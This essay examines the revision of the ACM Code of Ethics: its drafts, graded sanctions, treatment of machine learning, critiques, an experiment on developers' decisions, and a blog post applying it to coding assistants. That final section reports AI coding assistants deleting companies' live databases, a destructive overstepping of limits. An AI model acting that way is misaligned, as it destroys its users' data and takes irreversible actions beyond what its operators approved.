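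The argument is sound, but the drafters did not apply it consistently. Draft 3 had a fourth "must", in the guidance on old systems, and it described people as "obligated" to justify deliberate harm, which means the same thing. The adopted Code has five, including duties to report major risks and to admit a lack of expertise. It dropped the "must" in the preamble about supporting the public good, even though the drafters had singled it out as a reminder of their paramount concern.

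"Should" also makes a code harder to enforce. Becker quoted a commenter named Owens, who argued on ACM's discussion board that if all members had to follow the Code, it needed to be "free from controversy and enforceable", and that the text was neither.

Other people wanted a shorter Code, perhaps one that would fit on a business card. The task force agreed that length could put readers off, but wanted enough guidance to help people analyse a problem and notice less obvious effects. That is a good reason to keep the long text, but the task force could still have added a short version. The software engineering code, which Gotterbarn and Miller had worked on, came in both forms. The adopted Code's 25 numbered principles are too long for a business card but can serve as a summary.

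### From expulsion to graded sanctions

The task force also refused to put a full compliance procedure into the Code. It argued that anyone in computing could use the principles, whereas ACM's disciplinary rules covered only its own members and events, so rules on hearings and penalties belonged in the bylaws or another document. This was sensible because ACM can correct a faulty procedure without reopening the principles, and other societies can adopt the principles without ACM's disciplinary system. However, people commenting on the drafts could not see in them how ACM would enforce the Code.

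Under the 1992 Code, ACM reserved expulsion for "gross misconduct". Gotterbarn and colleagues made the rule sound harsher by writing that expulsion had been the Code's only consequence for missing any of its targets. Drafts 1 and 2 had stricter wording, which removed "gross misconduct" and allowed ACM to expel a member for any breach. Draft 3 introduced "remedial action", with expulsion as the most severe form, and the adopted Code refers members to a separate enforcement policy.

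Gotterbarn told Xconomy that, under the new approach, ACM wanted to talk with companies and individuals, help them think through their decisions and get them to repair any harm. But an organisation that let an employee keep bullying people at a conference might not be invited back.

In 2022, ACM's *Code of Ethics Enforcement Procedures* allowed sanctions of a letter of admonishment, counselling, community service, bans from conferences, volunteering or publishing, suspension, and expulsion. The chair of COPE decided which complaints to pursue and, after an inquiry, whether to recommend a sanction. A member who disagreed could have a hearing before the Council or, if ACM offered one, a panel of three. At a Council hearing, a sanction needed the votes of three-quarters of all Council members. Appeals went to ACM's president. They now go to a separate ACM committee, and anyone appealing must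 present new material or other substantive information.

ACM used its most severe sanction in June 2021, when the Council voted unanimously to expel a professor of computer engineering at the University of Florida. According to *Upholding ACM's Principles*, a notice in Communications of the ACM, he had given a graduate student the names of the reviewers of the student's paper and their scores, and had the student write messages for reviewers to post. He had also pressed the student to publish after the student warned that results might be wrong or falsified. ACM banned him from its publications until 2036. Gotterbarn probably helped write the notice, since its summary appears on *Don Gotterbarn*, the magazine's page of his articles.

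The publishing ban probably mattered more to a professor than losing membership. A programmer who never publishes or attends conferences has much less to fear from ACM, even under the graded system.

It is unclear how often ACM uses the milder sanctions. It normally keeps cases confidential, and COPE published this one only because the Council told it to. Communications of the ACM has acknowledged that some people argue ACM's importance in computing obliges it to say more about its findings.

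## Machine learning in the revised Code, and whether the Code affects decisions

Some commenters on Draft 1 asked for principles about particular technologies, including artificial intelligence (AI). COPE already received questions about AI, and commenters now worried about machines that make ethically significant decisions on their own. But the task force wanted wording that would outlast any one technology.

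In *Listening to Professional Voices*, the article on Draft 2, the drafters gave three reasons for refusing. The Code was meant for everyone in computing, so rules for one specialty were beyond its scope. They also thought the general principles were enough, and they took the same view of cybersecurity. Finally, COPE could revise supporting materials, such as case studies, much more easily than the Code itself.

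The last reason is the strongest, because ACM had left the 1992 Code unchanged for a quarter of a century. The second is weaker than it looks. As an example, the drafters said that principle 2.5, on evaluating systems and their risks, already implied that people working in AI should analyse the future effects of "self-mutating code". But they had just added two sentences to 2.5, one of them about "self-changing systems". That addition nearly stated the duty outright, so an AI developer hardly needed to derive it from a general principle.

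Gotterbarn took the same approach to fake news, which the adopted Code does not address in any detail. When Xconomy asked about it, he pointed to the principle on honesty and said people should ask themselves whether to facilitate things that are bad for society. "The code answers that question a thousand times," he said. "No, I should not." Engineers can learn from this answer that they should not help spread lies, but not how a social network should decide which stories are lies.

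### From "artifacts" to "machine learning"

The first trace of machine learning in the drafts is the word "artifacts" in principle 1.1 of Draft 1, which says that all people are stakeholders in "computing and its artifacts". The drafters later explained that "artifacts" included whatever emerges from a programmer's code, and that they had in mind algorithms produced by machine learning rather than directly by a designer. Few readers could have guessed this, and the explanation did not appear until the article on Draft 2, when that draft no longer contained the phrase.

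The same article described principle 3.7 as advocating deeper analysis of "emergent systems such as machine learning". But 3.7 is about systems that society comes to depend on, and the instruction to analyse emergent systems is in 1.2.

Some commenters still felt the Code did not deal with systems that learn or with algorithmic transparency, openness about how software reaches its results. In the article on Draft 3, Gotterbarn and colleagues agreed but again declined to name these technologies. They added transparency to principle 1.3, on honesty, and said the Code now addressed technologies "opaque even to their developers".

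This was a large claim for a small edit. ACM's comparison of the two drafts shows that Draft 2 already asked for full disclosure of a system's limitations and potential problems, and that Draft 3 mainly added the word "transparent". ACM's *Code of Ethics* of 1992 had required almost the same disclosure. Moreover, it is the professional who has to be transparent, and not the system. A developer who cannot explain why a model refused someone a loan can satisfy the principle by admitting it, which leaves the borrower none the wiser. (The adopted Code adds that professionals should disclose a system's capabilities too.)

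The drafters made a more substantial change to principle 2.5:

| Version | Systems that need "extraordinary care" | When to reassess unpredictable risks | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | None named | No instruction | Members *must* report signs of danger |
| Draft 2 | Self-changing systems | As the system "develops" | Professionals *should* report signs of danger |
| Draft 3 | Self-changing systems | As the system "evolves in use" | Professionals *should* report issues that might result in major risk |
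| Adopted Code | Machine learning systems | As the system "evolves in use" | Professionals *must* report such issues to appropriate parties |

A team could have read "develops" in Draft 2 as covering only the period before release. Draft 3 changed the wording to "evolves in use", which makes it clear that the duty continues after release.

The adopted Code mentions machine learning once and never mentions artificial intelligence. The mention is an exception to the policy that the drafters had defended in two articles. Neither article explains it, because the second came out with Draft 3, before the Code was adopted. The drafters had made a similar exception for cybersecurity. Perhaps they decided that engineers would recognise their own work in "machine learning" but not in "self-changing systems".

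The two terms also cover different software. Many machine learning models stay fixed after release, so they are not self-changing, but they can still be biased or fail on unfamiliar data. Some software changes itself without machine learning. Xconomy explained the new term as software that modifies its own actions as it works, which is closer to the old term's meaning. The next sentence of 2.5 names no technology and applies to any system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict, so it covers both kinds of software and is a better example of what the drafters said they wanted.

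Principle 3.7 follows the original policy throughout. It was new in Draft 1, and it depends on how much society relies on a system, whatever technique the system uses. The drafters made it stricter by changing "may be a duty" to develop a standard of care where none existed, the wording in Drafts 1 and 2, to a definite duty for computing professionals from Draft 3 onwards. The adopted Code also warns that even the simplest systems can affect all of society once they are part of everyday activities such as commerce or healthcare.

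COPE did produce supporting material on machine learning, including a case in ACM's booklet about Blocker Plus, a fictional filter that helps American schools and libraries block material harmful to children. Its makers train it on feedback from users and keep retraining it after release. Activist groups exploit the feedback, and the filter starts blocking pages about gay marriage, vaccination and climate change. According to the analysis, the makers should have protected the system better against misuse and must now correct it. The analysis cites 2.5 for the duty of extraordinary care but does not address whether they should have released a filter that strangers could retrain, although 2.5 raises that question.

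### An illustration: a hiring model

Suppose a company sells a model that ranks job applicants, and retrains it every month on its customers' latest hiring decisions. Before release, the company tested the model and found that it treated men and women alike. Several large customers then reject most applicants with career gaps. After six months, the model ranks these applicants near the bottom, and most of them are women who took time off to raise children.

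Under principle 1.3, the developers should tell customers that the rankings change every month and that the original test is weak evidence of how the current version performs. Whether they should also tell the applicants depends on whether applicants are "appropriate parties", a term that the Code does not define. There is a good case that they are, since they are the ones who lose the jobs.

Principle 1.4 forbids prejudicial discrimination on the basis of sex. Nobody at the company intended to discriminate, but the guidance also states that technology can worsen existing inequities and that professionals should avoid creating systems that disenfranchise people. The company should therefore look for patterns like this one and correct them. Rejected applicants also need some way to challenge the result.

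Principle 2.5 requires the developers to reassess the model's risks as it changes, which here probably means testing it after each retraining. Anyone who finds the pattern must report it if it might result in major risk.

Principle 3.7 applies if so many employers use the model that a low score shuts a person out of much of the job market. The company's leaders should then track how widely employers use the model, set policies for fair access, and make sure somebody develops standards for such systems if none exist.

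The first three principles apply to every computing professional involved, including the engineer who runs the monthly retraining. Leaders have the main responsibility under Principle 3.7, although the adopted Code applies the leadership principles to everyone. A personnel manager who relies on the rankings may be covered, because the Code is also meant for "anyone who uses computing technology in an impactful way".

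The clause "or it should not be deployed" leaves a lot to judgment. It allows a company to release a model with unpredictable risks if the company reassesses those risks frequently. The Code does not specify how often to reassess, who should do the testing, or how big a gap between men and women is too big. The clause also does not cover what to do when a system already in use fails a test. The duties to mitigate risk and minimise harm suggest withdrawing the model until it is fixed, but an engineer would still have to persuade a company whose customers are paying for it.

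### Gotterbarn on separate AI codes

By 2020 many companies, governments and professional bodies had published ethical principles for AI. In their ACM talk that June, Gotterbarn and Wolf asked whether multiple AI ethics codes were a great idea. Their slides made it fairly clear that they didn't think so. They mocked the attitude behind such codes as "No one has ever thought of this before, so I must do it myself".

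The slides are terse, but the argument seems to be that another list of principles does not address why people build bad systems. Developers concentrate on getting complicated software to work and lose sight of the people it affects. They also assume that only bad people do harm, so good people need not think about ethics. Some organisations go no further than "ethics theater", where they write a list of principles, put it on the wall and boast about it. Gotterbarn and Wolf offered the ACM Code as an existing tool with international support, along with a method for applying it to each project.

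One of their examples was an app for tracing the contacts of people with COVID-19. They asked whom the app might harm, whether privacy or technical complexity should come first, and whether anyone should build it at all. Asking these questions doesn't require a special code for contact tracing, and most would be useful for an AI system too.

As co-chairs of COPE, they had an obvious interest in the answer. Still, a developer who has to consult five overlapping codes may well consult none. The argument is less convincing against a code that adds specifics the ACM Code deliberately leaves out, such as how to test a model for bias. The claim that lists do little by themselves, if true, also applies to ACM's list.

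Other research gives the argument mixed support. Washington and Kuo (2020) analysed the language of data ethics codes and found that corporate codes conflated consumers with society. This finding favours a code that puts the public first, but they found the same fault in codes from professional associations. Principle 3.1 of the ACM Code does better, listing customers separately from other people affected "directly or indirectly".

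### Can a code for individuals reach companies?

Several critics have objected that the Code addresses individuals, although companies make many of the important decisions. Vakil and Higgs argued in Communications of the ACM in 2019 that focusing ethics on individuals' good or bad decisions obscures more complex interactions between ethics and technology, and they cited the Code's principles on honesty and respecting rules as examples of this focus. An engineer can be honest and still work on a harmful product.

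In a 2022 column quoted in Slashdot's *ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior*, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi wrote that machine bias was a serious problem but that the use of AI by large, powerful corporations was a bigger one. He also argued that surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from people's personal data, is legal but hard to reconcile with the Code's commitment to the public good.

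In *What's Missing in the ACM Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* (2023), Aaditeshwar Seth called for the Code to embrace goals such as equality and "overturning unjust social and economic structures" through technology. This goes well beyond the adopted text, under which professionals should give priority to less advantaged people when interests conflict and avoid creating oppressive systems. A programmer could do both without trying to change an existing unjust system.

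Two of the Code's drafters, Wolf and Flick, replied in *On the Ethics of Misapplying a Code of Ethics* (2024). They pointed out that Seth's examples were failures by corporations and governments, and said he had used the Code for a purpose it was not designed for. This addresses his examples but not his proposal, because ACM could still ask individuals to pursue equality.

They are mostly right about whom the Code addresses, but the drafts were less clear. In Drafts 1, 2 and 3, the leadership principles "generally apply" to organisations as well as their leaders. The adopted Code omits that wording, so the drafters evidently moved away from the position that critics now want them to take. They overlooked a reference in 3.7 to an organisation's "ethical obligations outlined in the Code". Wolf and Flick also defined the audience too narrowly when they described the Code as directed only at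 ACM members. Its preamble addresses all computing professionals, and the drafters had emphasised this in 2017.

Their practical objections are stronger. They imagined ACM investigating Alphabet over YouTube's recommendation system, which they said tends to lead people to extreme content. ACM would need interviewers, and employees might be afraid to talk. It could publicly condemn Alphabet, but large technology companies help pay for computing conferences and might retaliate. ACM might then go easier on its sponsors than on everyone else. Wolf and Flick suggested a "name and praise" system instead, in which a professional society would identify both companies that follow good practices and ways to check that the practices work. They acknowledged that this had limitations too, and the worst companies would surely not apply.

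A code can also reach companies through their employees. Gotterbarn told Xconomy that he was encouraged by the thousands of Google employees who had protested in April 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that might have used Google's AI to better target drone strikes. The protest is evidence that employees will sometimes act together on ethical grounds, but it came two months before the Council adopted the Code, so it is not evidence that the new Code leads them to do so.

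### An experiment on developers' decisions

The best direct evidence on whether the Code affects decisions comes from McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill's *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018). They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers a questionnaire about 11 ethical dilemmas. Some came from questions on an online forum for programmers, some from an earlier study of business students, and two resembled recent scandals. The topics included collecting users' data, reporting problems and being honest with customers, but not machine learning.

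Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer. The researchers told about half of them, chosen at random, that the company's culture was built on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was built on the ACM Code, showed them a brief version and gave them a link to the full text. The students saw Draft 2 because the final Code was not yet available. The paper implies that the professionals, who took part later, saw the adopted text. For each dilemma, participants chose one of two actions or said they were unsure.

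The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any dilemma, for students or professionals. The result was the same when they repeated the analysis with only the students who had opened the full Code or spent at least thirty seconds on the page describing the company.

One dilemma was based on the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software detected official tests and reduced pollution only while they were running. About four in ten of the experienced developers said they would write such software, including 21 of the 49 who had just seen the Code, which calls for honesty, and 21 of the 56 who had not. (The published table labels the answers only A and B, but the paper's other figures for the students fit only if the answers are read this way.)

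None of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story said they would write the software. McNamara and colleagues suggested that reminding developers of notorious cases might work better than a code. The idea is worth testing, but the study did not randomly assign students to learn about the scandal, and students who follow such news may be more careful anyway.

With about fifty professionals in each group, the study would usually have missed a modest effect, such as a rise from 40% to 50% in the share choosing the better action. On some dilemmas almost everybody gave the same answer, so the Code could do little to improve the answers. For example, only one of the 63 students said they would take company data home on a personal drive. The researchers also measured what people said they would do, not what they did at work.

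Participants in the comparison group had also heard that their company cared about ethics, and 39 of the 105 professionals already knew that ACM had a code. The experiment therefore tested whether a brief look at the Code adds anything to a general reminder about ethics. It did not test the effect of years of teaching, or of writing relevant principles into a project's requirements, as Gotterbarn and Wolf recommended.

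McNamara and colleagues cited six studies from other fields that found fewer unethical decisions where a code was present, and two that found no significant effect. Emerson Murphy-Hill told his university's news service that it was admirable for ACM to keep its code up to date, but that the question now was what else the profession could do to promote ethical behaviour (NC State, 2018).

No one seems to have repeated the experiment on a larger scale. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) used the result to argue that guidelines alone do not affect professionals' decisions. The experiment does not support a claim that strong, because a small study can miss a real effect.

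### Applying the Code to coding assistants

People do still use the Code to think about new technology. In November 2026, Lee (2026), in *On applying ethics to the LLMs and coding assistants situation*, a post on a software engineering blog, applied three of its principles to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and AI coding tools. (Graham Lee wrongly describes the Code as a joint work of ACM, IFIP and IEEE.)

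Lee used principle 1.1 to criticise Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for his warnings about lost white-collar jobs, which Lee read as overselling the product to managers. Under 1.2 he considered coding assistants that had deleted companies' live databases, and called the deletions "unjustified destruction of information". He granted that people make such mistakes too, but thought these were foreseeable. He was less worried about the energy and water that data centres use, and preferred a sustainability plan to a ban on the technology, perhaps with a moratorium until the plan was ready. On 1.5, which concerns respect for creative work, he concluded only that society has not agreed on what is acceptable.

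Most of his judgments are about companies, so Wolf and Flick would presumably say that he was misapplying the Code. This seems harmless, because an engineer deciding whether to use a product has good reason to ask how its maker behaves.

Lee objected that companies display AI-generated advice prominently and add only a discreet warning that it might be wrong. He did not use principle 2.5, although it fits this complaint well and is the only principle that names machine learning. Such a warning might satisfy the duty of disclosure in 1.3, but under 2.5 professionals should also mitigate the risk, for instance by preventing a coding assistant from deleting a live database without a person's approval. Draft 3 called for extraordinary care with self-changing systems, which would have excluded a language model that stays fixed after release. The wording was changed late in the revision, and the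 adopted Code covers such a model.
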